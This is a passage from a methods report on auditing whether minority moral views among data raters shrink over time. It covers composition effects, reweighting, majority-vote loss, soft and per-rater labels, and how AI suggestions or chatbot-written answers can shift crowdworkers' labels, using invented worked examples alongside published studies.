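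where the barred *w* is a group's average share across the two cohorts and *n* is its number of raters. This comes to about 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 4.2. It includes zero, so the project hasn't established a change of opinion. It also includes a fall of 4 points, so the project can't rule out a large one. The composition effect is much clearer, with an interval of about 2.4 to 4.6.

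With the same mix of raters, the project would need about 4,700 people per cohort for an 80% chance of detecting a within-group fall of 1.7 points. Recruiting more observant raters, the group that has shrunk, would help most, because the 150 in the second cohort account for nearly 40% of the variance (the standard error squared).

Even a significant within-group fall wouldn't prove that anybody's opinion had changed, because people can drop out selectively within a group. Suppose people who object to comforting lies had become a fifth less likely to take the work, whether or not they were observant. Dissent would fall from 30% to 25.5% among observant raters and from 5% to 4% among the rest. The within-group fall would be about 1.7 points, even though nobody had changed their opinion.

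The calculation also depends on choosing a trait whose share has changed. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a U.S. Census Bureau manual, uses poverty as an example. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet a change in racial mix may explain little of the difference in poverty between two years. Similarly, if 30% of both invented cohorts had been observant, the composition effect would have been zero, however strongly observance predicted dissent. As with the anchor items, a project should decide in advance which traits are likely to predict the moral answer, record them in both cohorts, and publish the decomposition for each trait.

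### Reweighting and its limits

Reweighting counts some raters more than others so that a cohort matches a chosen mix. The second invented cohort would have the same mix as the first if each observant rater counted as two people and each of the others as 0.82. Weighted dissent in the second cohort is then 10.6%, down 1.9 points from 12.5%.

A project that wants to describe an outside population instead of its own raters can also weight both cohorts to match that population. If 20% of the population were observant, weighted dissent would fall from 10.0% to 8.4%, or 1.6 points. The size of the fall depends on the population chosen because observant raters changed more than the others, so the project should choose the population before it sees the results.

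Large weights make an estimate less precise. If only 20 of the second cohort's 1,000 raters had been observant, each would have to count as 15 people to restore the original mix. By a standard rule of thumb, the estimate would then be about as precise as one from 200 equally weighted raters, and a mistaken answer from one of the 20 would move it by 1.5 points.

If no observant raters had signed up, the project would have no answers from them to weight. It could only report dissent among the others, about 4%, even if dissent in the full population were still 12.5%. Some projects merge an empty group with a similar one, but that assumes the missing people would have answered like the people who replaced them, which is what the project needs to find out.

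Difallah and his co-authors faced a milder version of this problem. Indian workers were more likely than others to take their survey, so the raw results overrepresented them. Because the survey ran continuously and people could retake it every 30 days, the researchers could use repeat visits to estimate how likely different workers were to take part, and correct for it. This method can account for people who take part rarely, but not for people who refuse all AI work on principle, because they never appear in the records.

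### Whether demographic traits track moral views

Projects that collect any information about their raters usually collect age and gender. Weighting by these traits corrects for changes in recruitment only if the traits are related to how raters answer the moral questions, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) is a study of "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities for behaviour that people find morally wrong. Its 57 unpaid raters were students, activists and researchers. Each was asked to judge 210 YouTube comments about six celebrities and filled in a questionnaire on *moral foundations*, which measures how much a person cares about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These scores showed no significant link to a rater's gender, age or status as a student, activist or researcher.

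The study was too small to rule out such links. With 57 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.26 to be significant, so moderate correlations could easily go undetected. The raters were also fairly alike: 48 described themselves as white, 38 were Italian and 36 belonged to Generation Z. Lo and colleagues left out nationality and ethnicity because the groups were so uneven, and education because it depended on the type of rater.

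Moral profiles did seem to matter for particular celebrities. The researchers divided the raters into two clusters by their questionnaire answers. The 16 people who valued loyalty, authority and purity more saw 21% of the comments about J.K. Rowling as attacks on her, compared with 13% for the other 41. Yet both clusters gave comments the same average score for unacceptability, 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, because differences over one celebrity offset differences over another. The significance tests compared labels rather than people, so they probably overstate the evidence from a cluster of 16. Still, a project that weighted these raters by age and gender could easily have missed a change in their mix of moral profiles.

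*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found clear differences between parts of the world. Its 4,309 participants in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of English-language comments and answered a newer version of the moral questionnaire. For each of eight regions, the study divided the agreement among the region's raters by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that the region has a distinct perspective. The ratio was significantly above 1 in six regions and was highest in Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31).

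Davani and colleagues also sorted the raters into six clusters by moral values, ignoring region. The cluster that agreed most with all the moral statements came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab world, but no cluster matched a region. One cluster had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's, while four had ratios close to 1 and one had a ratio of 0.75. They conclude that moral values shape the regional differences. Their results fit that conclusion, but they analysed regions and moral clusters separately, so they don't show how much of the regional difference would remain among people with the same values. Agreement was low inside every region (between 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 is perfect), so a rater's region is a poor guide to their answers.

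The two studies are compatible, because country may be related to moral views across 21 countries even if age and gender are not within one mostly Italian group. Weighting by country is therefore a sensible but incomplete response to a shift like the one on Mechanical Turk in 2009. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported good English, and such people may not be typical of Egypt or China. If a project's second cohort had more fluent English speakers from the same countries, weighting by country wouldn't reveal the change.

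Other studies also find large differences between groups, along with much variation that groups don't explain. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations*, a 2025 analysis of sexism labels, found that the odds of a Black rater calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white rater. If 12.5% of white raters called a tweet sexist, that ratio would imply that 44% of Black raters did. The same analysis attributed 92% of the variance in labels to differences between tweets. Raters' backgrounds can still matter when two cohorts answer the same anchor item, because differences between items cannot contribute to the change but differences between groups of raters can.

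*Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested whether language models could predict individual raters' answers. Models that learned from a rater's previous labels did better than models given only the rater's demographic traits, and what the models learned about traits didn't carry over to new raters. A project can therefore ask both cohorts some extra anchor questions and group raters by their answers, although those answers may also have changed, as explained below.

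The most relevant evidence for the invented example comes from *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026). Its model placed raters close together if they labelled toxic comments similarly, and those who consider religion important formed a tighter group than the rest. This is only a pattern in a two-dimensional plot, but it suggests that religious commitment is worth recording. Datasets record moral attitudes less often than demographic traits. *Who and What?* (2026) lists the rater traits recorded in four datasets, and only D3CODE includes moral foundations.

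### Measuring moral attitudes without hiding the effect

If demographic traits are poor substitutes for moral attitudes, the obvious solution is to measure the attitudes directly and weight on those, but the timing of the questions matters. Davani and colleagues gave the moral questionnaire after their raters had judged 40 comments, many of them chosen to provoke disagreement. Reading insults for an hour, or seeing AI suggestions, might affect how somebody answers a question about harm or respect, in which case the attitude score would partly reflect the task.

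Asking right before the task creates a different problem, because a question about the value of honesty could influence the next answer about lying. It is safer to ask when people sign up, at least several days before they see an anchor item, and to use the same questions and the same delay for both cohorts.

Early measurement can still miss changes in opinion, since AI use outside the task may have changed a rater's attitudes months before sign-up. In another invented case, exactly the same kinds of people sign up both times. In the first cohort, 30% believe that honesty matters more than comfort, and 30% of those believers say that the comforting lie is wrong, compared with 5% of everyone else. Before the second cohort signs up, half of the believers drop that belief because of conversations with chatbots, and they now answer like everyone else. Dissent falls from 12.5% in the first cohort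 to 8.75% in the second.

If the project weights on this belief, it will restore believers to 30% of the cohort and find that dissent is still 12.5%. The decomposition would likewise attribute the entire 3.75-point fall to composition, although all of it came from people changing their minds. Statisticians call this controlling for a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. AI changed the answers partly through this belief, so holding it constant removes the effect that the project set out to find.

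Weights should therefore be based mainly on traits that AI can't have changed, such as year of birth, the country where a rater grew up, or childhood religion. Current observance is less safe because if some raters stopped attending services after their beliefs changed, the decomposition above would count this as a change in recruitment. Childhood religion avoids this problem, but it probably predicts present moral views less well, so weighting on it will correct less of any real change in the pool's composition.

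A project can report the fall in support for a minority view twice, weighting raters first on fixed traits alone and then on fixed traits and attitudes together. If the two results are similar, the choice of weights hardly matters. If adding attitudes makes most of the fall disappear, either the project recruited people with different attitudes or the same kinds of people now think differently. Two separate samples can't distinguish these explanations. With a panel, where the same people answer in each round, the project can weight members on the attitudes they reported in the first round and then see whose answers changed.

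## Checking whether majority aggregation removed the minority

Majority aggregation happens after raters have answered, so it can remove most of the dissent from a finished dataset even if the raters and their opinions stay the same. Changes in recruitment or opinion affect the answers themselves.

### How often a minority answer wins the vote

Suppose three randomly drawn raters judge an item, and each has a probability *p* of giving the minority answer. That answer wins if at least two of them give it:

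$$W_3(p) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If 12.5% of raters dissent on every item, the minority answer wins 4.3% of items. With five raters it needs three votes:

$$W_5(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The minority view then wins 1.6% of items, and 0.6% with seven raters. Adding raters gives a better estimate of dissent in the raw answers but makes it less likely that any dissent survives the vote.

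Aggregated labels also exaggerate changes in the share of dissenting answers, *p*. With three raters per item, halving a small *p* cuts the share of items the minority wins to roughly a quarter. If *p* falls from 12.5% to 7.3%, a 42% drop, the share of items the minority wins falls from 4.3% to 1.5%, a 65% drop.

If a second round of raters reproduced the three-rater result, 4.3% of their answers would dissent. Taking the majority of each group of three answers would leave about 0.5% dissenting. The two rounds of majority voting would then have removed about 96% of the original dissent.

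The loss is smaller when dissent clusters on particular items. In each row below, 12.5% of all answers dissent.

| How dissent is spread | Items the minority answer wins, three raters | Items it wins, five raters |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% on every item | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| 25% on half the items, none on the rest | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| 50% on a quarter of the items, none on the rest | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 75% on a sixth of the items, none on the rest | 14.1% | 14.9% |

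In the last row, the answer that is rare overall is the majority answer on a few items, and the vote slightly increases its share. A project therefore needs more than the average rate of dissent to work out how much of the minority view the vote removed.

The calculation also assumes new raters for each item. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, in which the same three native speakers of each dialect judged all the comments in that dialect for sexism. If 12.5% of possible raters held a consistent minority view, a panel of three would include at least two of them only 4.3% of the time. The majority label would match the minority view on every item it applied to with such a panel, and on none with any other.

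### Return paths from old labels to new raters

Aggregation cannot reduce dissent in a cohort's own raw answers, because the raters answer before anyone counts the votes. In the invented example, the vote on the second cohort's answers therefore can't have caused the fall in dissent.

The majority vote on the first cohort's answers could have contributed to the fall in dissent, but only through a *return path*, a way for finished labels to influence who answers next or how they answer. Without one, a new cohort from the same population would again dissent at 12.5%, no matter how often earlier projects had aggregated their labels. To explain the whole fall in this invented example, a return path would have to move the new cohort's dissent rate about 63% of the way from 12.5% to the 4.3% that survives a three-rater vote.

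One return path is the gold question, an item with a fixed correct answer that researchers hide among the others to catch careless raters. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) describes gold questions taken from posts on which all earlier raters from every country had agreed. The researchers added newly unanimous posts as the study went on and kept only the raters who passed every check. After every 30 posts, the raters for *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022) had to pass a quiz on ordinary posts whose answers the researchers had fixed in a pilot study.

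Unanimous posts are a sensible choice for gold questions, but a small group is often unanimous by luck, as the third section showed. Suppose the invented project made the widow question from the second section a gold question, with "not wrong" as the correct answer. Suppose also that 125 of 1,000 raters objected to lying to the dying relative, and that 125 failed the widow question, including 90 of the objectors. Removing everyone who failed would leave 35 objectors among 875 raters, or 4.0%. A project that screened only its second cohort this way would report a fall from 12.5% to 4.0%, even if both cohorts held identical views.

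Instructions can form another return path. The raters for *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech dataset, marked the words that made a post hateful, and their initial agreement was 61% to 80%. To improve consistency, the researchers held extra guidance sessions and had the raters label the dataset again, and agreement rose. The sessions may have cleared up real confusion, or they may have taught raters which answers the researchers expected. To tell these apart, a project would have to keep the first set of answers and ask the raters who changed theirs why.

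Projects may also select raters by their answers. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, gave 621 people a pilot task and kept the 253 who could classify posts "accurately". Judging accuracy requires an answer key, so people who drew the line between offensive and hateful speech in an unusual place could have failed along with careless raters. For the Arabic dataset, an early pilot admitted raters whose labels "diverged markedly" from the others', including one of a different nationality. Bazaid and Zubiaga then required raters to be nationals of the target country who were born and still lived there. This was reasonable for a dataset about each country's own judgments, but it shows how disagreement in one round can change recruitment for the next.

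Raters may change their answers without being told to. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025. They report that the threat of non-payment pushes some workers, particularly in poorer countries, to suppress their own views and guess what the client wants. They also argue that a project can only reach high agreement scores by eliminating dissenting raters or labels. This is too strong, because clearer questions also raise agreement. Their search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which favour papers critical of current practice, and they don't measure how much dissent is lost. The review is therefore better evidence that these pressures exist than that they have large effects.

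Finally, aggregated labels reach later raters through models. Developers train a model on the labels, and raters see its suggestions while they work. The next section covers the effects of these suggestions and of showing raters an earlier majority.

A project can test whether its new instructions or checks reduce dissent by giving a random part of its second cohort the first cohort's instructions and purely factual checks, such as whether a story mentions a hospital. If these raters dissent more than the rest, the new instructions or checks are suppressing dissent or screening it out.

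### Finding the step where dissent falls

The audit measures the minority share in the raw answers, in the answers that pass screening, in the aggregated labels, and in the predictions of a model trained on those labels. Suppose each invented cohort also judged 1,000 short stories about comforting lies, with three raters per story and the same overall dissent as before, spread evenly. A filter removes some careless raters and some dissenters, and the project replaces them so that every story still has three answers.

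| Share of "wrong" in | First cohort | Second cohort | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 12.5% | 7.3% | 42% |
| Screened answers | 10.0% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Aggregated labels | 2.8% | 1.0% | 65% |
| Model predictions | 0% | 0% | none left to lose |

Each column shows where the project loses dissent. In the first cohort, screening removes a fifth of the dissent and the vote removes most of the rest. The model removes what is left. Because dissent is spread evenly across the stories, "wrong" won on those that happened to draw two dissenters. Those stories can't be predicted from their text, so the model's best prediction for any story is "not wrong".

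The rows show that the whole fall between cohorts was already present in the raw answers, and that the filter was equally strict both times. If raw dissent had been 12.5% in both cohorts and the screened share had fallen in the second, the filter would have been responsible.

An audit must compare the same items at every stage. Mathew and colleagues left out 919 of their 20,148 posts because each post's three raters had all chosen different labels. If an audit included those posts in the raw answers but not in the aggregated labels, the loss from dropping them would look like an effect of the majority vote.

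A project should also check which items a model's dissenting predictions fall on. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, the commercial language model GPT-5.6 Terra labelled as sexist 18% to 23% of the comments that no rater had called sexist. Among 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and smaller, specially trained models got right, the largest group was 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice. All three raters had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist. A model can therefore use a rare label as often as the raters do overall, yet apply it to comments that none of them gave that label.

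Pandya and colleagues provide real figures for the last two stages. One of their sexism datasets has three raters per post and 11 detailed categories. "Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice" made up 3.28% of the majority labels in the test data, but only 0.15% of the predictions from each of two language models trained on majority labels. The share for the category covering support for mistreating individual women fell from 2.82% to less than 1%. Both models predicted the detailed categories poorly, so these losses partly reflect the difficulty of learning from few examples.

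They also tried the opposite of a majority vote, giving each post the label that the fewest raters had chosen. Five categories that raters easily overlook, including threats and dehumanization, made up 26.13% of the labels under this rule, 10.88% under majority aggregation and 12.02% when an expert decided. But the gap between the first two figures overstates what the majority vote removed, so the raw answers are the right baseline. On the first cohort's invented stories before screening, the fewest-votes rule would label 28.9% "wrong", although raters chose "wrong" in only 12.5% of their answers.

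An expert then judged 100 disputed posts from each of two datasets and found the disagreement valid for 76% of the posts in this dataset and 69% in the other. A disagreement counted as valid if someone could explain and justify the minority label, which is a generous standard. In the dataset with 11 categories, many of the valid disagreements arose because a post fitted several categories and raters could pick only one.

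The four totals don't show whose answers the vote discards. In the comparison by Prabhakaran and colleagues described in the first section, more than 450 of the 1,481 raters on the sentiment task had very low agreement with the majority label, whereas the majority labels for joy represented most raters about equally well. Agreement with the majority label differed significantly between Black and white raters, but not by gender or political affiliation. Each rater's own answer counted toward the majority label, which inflated the measured agreement. With three or four raters per item, an audit should compare each rater only with the others.

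### Majority, soft and per-rater labels in HateXplain

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied what happens to models when raters disagree. They used HateXplain, in which three raters labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 42.6% were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that raters draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. This is plausible, but careless raters would also be most likely to confuse the two closest categories.

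They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model released in 2018. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third had a shared core and a separate output for each of 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-rater outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
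| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Disputed posts where the prediction matched an outvoted rater | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong on a hateful/offensive split | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

All three versions were much less accurate on disputed posts, by 28 percentage points for the per-rater version and 22 for the other two. Soft labels made no significant difference.

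Part of this gap is built into the test, because accuracy here means matching the majority label, so a model that gives the outvoted rater's label is marked wrong. On posts that split the three original raters two to one, a rater picked at random would score only 67% and would be the outvoted rater the other 33% of the time. The models matched an outvoted rater almost that often, though some of these matches were probably ordinary errors. Accuracy on disputed posts is therefore a poor measure of how much minority opinion a model has lost.

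The version trained on majority labels had the highest confidence scores when it was wrong on a hateful/offensive split, probably because its training data recorded two-to-one and unanimous votes the same way.

Averaging is a simpler explanation for the per-rater result than a failure to learn individual views. To make a prediction, Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the outputs for all 106 raters, which aggregated them again. They acknowledge that this can remove minority answers that the separate outputs had learned.

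The words raters highlighted to justify their labels are evidence that the disagreement was not mere error. If dissenters had simply misread the posts, they should have highlighted different words from the other raters. For each pair of raters on a hateful/offensive split, overlap is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could explain. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

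The original HateXplain paper weakens this argument. Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights after the vote and asked for words that could justify the winning label. Someone who voted "offensive" may therefore have highlighted words to justify "hateful". The researchers tried to use the original raters, but "this was not always possible", so some highlights came from people who had not voted on the post. Slurs are also so conspicuous that even a careless reader would probably mark them.

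Repeated labels in the Arabic study are better evidence. When its raters saw 96 comments again in a later batch, they gave the same answer 93.4% of the time. By the method in the second section, this implies a slip rate of about 3.4%. Slips alone would split the three raters on about 10% of comments, but they disagreed on 34.1%. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from stable differences between raters, although these could include consistent misreadings of the guidelines.

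The HateXplain study has other limits, most of which Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. Three raters per post are too few to tell a different view from a misreading, and the dataset has no information about the raters' backgrounds. The experiments cover only one dataset and one small model, and only a single cohort, so they provide no evidence that dissent declines over time.

### Keeping the disagreement in the training data

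Soft labels preserve dissent in the training data, but the dissent can still disappear when the model is used. If a model correctly assigns a 12.5% probability to the answer "wrong" on every story, it will never output "wrong" if the developer always takes the most probable answer. Developers who use soft labels should therefore check the predicted probabilities as well as the final answers.

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested soft labels more fairly than the HateXplain study did, by comparing predictions with the share of raters who chose each label. In seven of eight comparisons, soft labels brought the predictions of specially trained models closer to those shares on disputed comments. In six of the eight, soft labels moved the predictions further from the shares on unanimous comments, because they made predictions less extreme on all comments. The models still didn't reliably identify disputed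 comments. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.67, compared with about 0.6 for a simple model that used only word frequencies.

The choice of score can decide which method looks best. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in which the team that came first at predicting majority labels placed 14th to 16th when the organizers scored predicted label distributions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement with separate tasks for predicting an item's label distribution and predicting each named rater's answer. The second task is the stricter test for minority views, because a model can predict the distribution correctly without identifying who dissents.

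Per-rater models need many answers from each person. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and aggregates only within each group. A minority view then survives if its holders end up in a group of their own. However, the method sets the number of groups equal to the smallest number of raters on any item, so a dataset with three raters per item gets at most three groups. A small minority could easily end up in a larger group and be outvoted. *NUTMEG*, covered in the second section, avoids this by using known groups, but it assumes that each group shares one view.

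Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, address the shortage of raters by pooling items. They group posts with similar text, similar label distributions or both, and give each post the combined distribution of its group. Models trained on the pooled distributions predicted raters' answers better than models trained on each post's few labels. Pooling works well when dissent is similar across related items. If most raters object to one story and hardly anyone objects to the others in its group, pooling will make the dissent look moderate on all of them.

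Another approach is to predict how a chosen panel would vote. Munir and colleagues cite a study of "jury learning", in which changing the makeup of the panel altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. The developer has to choose the panel openly, whereas in an ordinary majority vote the panel is whoever happened to be recruited.

### Averaging preferences instead of votes

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a proposal to resolve dilemmas faced by self-driving cars by averaging people's values instead of voting on each case. The system represents each person's preferences as a vector, a list of weights on features such as the age of the people at risk. It then averages the vectors and uses the result to decide every case.

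They consider a minority that makes up a share α of the population, and assume that everybody within a group has the same preferences. If φ is the angle between the two groups' vectors, the groups disagree on a fraction φ/180° of choices. In their model, the minority gets its way in this share of the disputes:

$$S = \frac{1}{\varphi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}\right)$$

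For a minority of 12.5%, the share is 11.0% when the groups disagree on a third of all choices, 9.0% when they disagree on half, and 3.1% when they disagree on five-sixths. The minority would always lose a vote of the whole population, so it does better here, but its influence shrinks as the disagreement grows.

These figures apply when both groups answer honestly. If each group instead reports whatever vector best serves it, the majority can exaggerate its position enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority then wins every dispute whenever a stable outcome exists, meaning one in which neither group could gain by changing its report. Paid raters seldom have the information or motive to report strategically, so the honest case is more relevant to labelling.

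Taking the median of each weight would be worse, because the majority would win every dispute even if everyone answered honestly. Choosing one person at random and following that person's preferences gives the minority exactly its 12.5% share and removes any reason to lie, but it leaves important decisions to chance. Each item matters less in labelling, so a project could use one randomly chosen rater's answer per item. This would keep the expected minority share at 12.5%, as soft labels do, but each label would be noisier.

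### The case for aggregating

The best argument for a majority vote is that it removes most mistakes. At the 4.2% slip rate estimated in the second section, a vote of three raters gives the wrong answer only 0.5% of the time on questions where everyone holds the same view. The same formula reduces a 12.5% minority to 4.3%, because an answer counts the same whether it is a slip or a conviction. Aggregation therefore suits factual items. On moral items, a project can reduce slips by asking raters again or asking them related questions, which keeps consistent dissenters in the data.

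*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on modelling disagreement, notes that voting can fail even when a question has a right answer, because the true experts may be outnumbered.

Training and checking separate models for many raters takes more work than training one, and projects can rarely afford enough raters to measure a small minority on every item. But storing individual answers costs almost nothing, because projects have already collected them before aggregating. Publishing them safely takes more care, because detailed background information could identify raters.

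Some uses also require a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment or leave it up. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats aggregation as a problem of social choice, the theory of how groups reach joint decisions, and so as a choice among rules rather than a search for one true label. Pandya and colleagues suggest that the rule should depend on the purpose. A live-streaming channel that tolerates no sexism might act on a single rater's objection, while a large social network might wait for a majority. A project can apply either rule later if it keeps the individual answers, because minority objections can't be recovered from majority labels alone.

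Muhumuza and colleagues would rather change how labels are collected. They recommend replacing the choice between "offensive" and "hateful" with a graded scale of harm, sending disputed posts to people for review, and recruiting raters from the communities that the posts attack. Those raters would be exposed to abuse aimed at them, so the researchers also call for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support. Reviewing disputed posts requires finding them first, which the models in the Arabic study couldn't do reliably. A graded scale would also prevent comparison with earlier cohorts unless the project kept its anchor items in their old form.

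## Checking whether AI help during labelling changed the answers

A rater may adopt a model's suggestion shown on the screen, or may submit a chatbot's answer as their own. In the first case, the rater has still judged the item, although the suggestion changed the view they expressed. In the second, the rater has in effect left the sample, because the answer the project paid them for came from a model.

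Adoption and substitution can produce the same result on a single item. Suppose the AI always answers "not wrong" to the invented question about lying to a dying relative. Dissent would fall from 12.5% to 7.3% if 52 of the 125 would-be dissenters adopted its answer. The same drop would occur if about 416 of the 1,000 raters submitted chatbot answers, because about 52 of them would otherwise have dissented. Removing suggestions from the screen would stop adoption but not substitution. Weighting raters by age or religion wouldn't correct for substitution either, because the weights would be based on the account owners' traits even though a model gave the answers.

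AI use could increase dissent as well as reduce it. If popular chatbots gave the dissenting answer, "wrong", both adoption and substitution would increase dissent. A project should therefore ask several widely used models about each anchor item more than once and keep the dated answers. These show whether AI use would raise or lower dissent on each item, and are also required for the detection method described below.

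### What suggestions did in a controlled experiment

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance, in which 410 raters made over 7,000 annotations. The main part used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people read each quote and marked which of 20 themes it contained, such as mistrust of vaccines. A control group worked unaided, while three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One of these groups saw a plain list, another saw a list identified as AI-generated, and the third saw the labels already highlighted in the answer form.

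The raters adopted many of the suggestions. This table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that enough raters also applied.

| Raters who had to apply the label | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Individual raters may have changed their answers less than the first row suggests, because a voting threshold can exaggerate a shift. The percentages don't show how many suggested labels had only one or two supporters. Depending on that number, the average rater's chance of applying a suggested label rose by between about 11 and 48 percentage points.

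Raters adopted the suggestions despite being told that they came from AI. Checking for careless work would not have revealed this influence. Raters who saw suggestions did not fail significantly more comprehension checks than the control group, and they reported more confidence in their answers. They also took no less time, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may have slowed them down.

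Suggestions can also make a rare label common. Without help, a majority of raters agreed for only four quotes that the speaker had based a vaccine decision on data. When raters saw GPT-4's list, a majority agreed for 19. A measure of diversity could therefore rise even as raters' answers moved towards the model's. To detect whether raters are adopting suggestions, a project should count how often their answers match the suggestion on each item.

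When raters adopt a model's suggestions, testing the model on their labels also inflates its results, because the test partly compares the model with itself. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels. The same answers scored 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list. Llama 3.1, an openly available model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

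These effects come from a task in which raters marked themes, so their size may differ for moral judgments. AI suggestions may sway moral judgments less, because a rater may welcome a theme they overlooked, but someone who thinks a comforting lie wrongs the dying hasn't overlooked anything. The effect may also be larger, since raters can check a suggested theme against the quote but have no similar check for a moral verdict.

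The models are also old. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with three trained human coders on texts from 14 political science studies. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. If the same is true of moral items, a new model's suggestions will match the majority answer more often than GPT-4's did. Most raters would then already agree with the suggestions, so mainly dissenters would feel pressure to change their answers. Nakamura and colleagues did not show suggestions to anyone, so this is a prediction.

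### Evidence from moral and safety labels

The closest evidence on moral ratings comes from *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), in which raters judged how acceptable an action was in the situation shown in a picture. A model had rated the same actions on the same five-point scale, and the interface asked raters to reconfirm any score that differed from the model's by at least one point. This happened for 5,284 of the 21,977 scenarios (24.0%), and raters changed their scores in 366 of those cases (6.9%).

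The low figure suggests that people seldom change a moral rating just because a program prompts them to reconsider. But Park and colleagues had no unassisted comparison group, and they don't report whether the changed scores moved towards the model's. They also asked only raters who disagreed with the model to reconsider, which can make ordinary inconsistency look like persuasion, as the second section showed.

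*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, reports a more direct check. Its raters first labelled posts with hints from a model, then labelled 500 new posts without them. Agreement was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, and the researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible influence.

That conclusion is too strong, because raters can agree just as often as before but on different answers. The raters had also worked with the hints before the unaided round, so they may have learned to label posts as the model did. Filtering the labels afterwards raised agreement to 0.94 in both rounds, so if this project lost sincere dissent, the filter is a more likely cause than the hints. A better test would give the same posts to two randomly chosen groups, show hints to only one, and compare how often each group's answers match the hints.

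### How many raters submit AI answers

Estimates of undisclosed AI use mostly concern written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen AI-generated answers.

This is a share of researchers, not of workers, so a researcher who caught one worker counts the same as one who caught half of them. The survey may also have attracted people who had already encountered the problem. Other researchers may have missed AI answers, since 60% of those with more than five years' experience reported them, a higher rate than among those with one or two years.

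Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two estimates of how many workers use language models. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on them when producing text. In a 2025 study of Prolific, another platform for recruiting participants, 34% of people said they had used them for open-ended questions. Self-reports probably miss some users, since people have reasons not to admit using them.

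None of these figures applies to multiple-choice questions. Raters in a hurry have less reason to use a chatbot for these, because clicking an answer is faster than pasting in a story. But automated agents can now complete whole surveys without a person, which removes the need to paste anything. AI use also leaves fewer traces in multiple-choice answers. Researchers who had noticed AI use most often cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, but multiple-choice answers have no writing style, and raters who don't read the question also finish quickly.

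The missing estimate matters a great deal. If 34% of the second invented cohort had submitted chatbot answers, all of them "not wrong", dissent would have fallen from 12.5% to 8.25%, about four-fifths of the observed fall.

Projects try to prevent AI use with warnings, by disabling copy and paste, or by showing text as an image. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that workers can bypass technical barriers and that warnings may give them the idea of using AI. Showing text as an image also changes what raters see, which can itself shift their answers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) used supervised sessions to discourage participating writers from turning to AI tools. Supervision is probably more effective, but a rater who feels watched may be less willing to give an unpopular answer.

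### Detecting AI answers without an answer key

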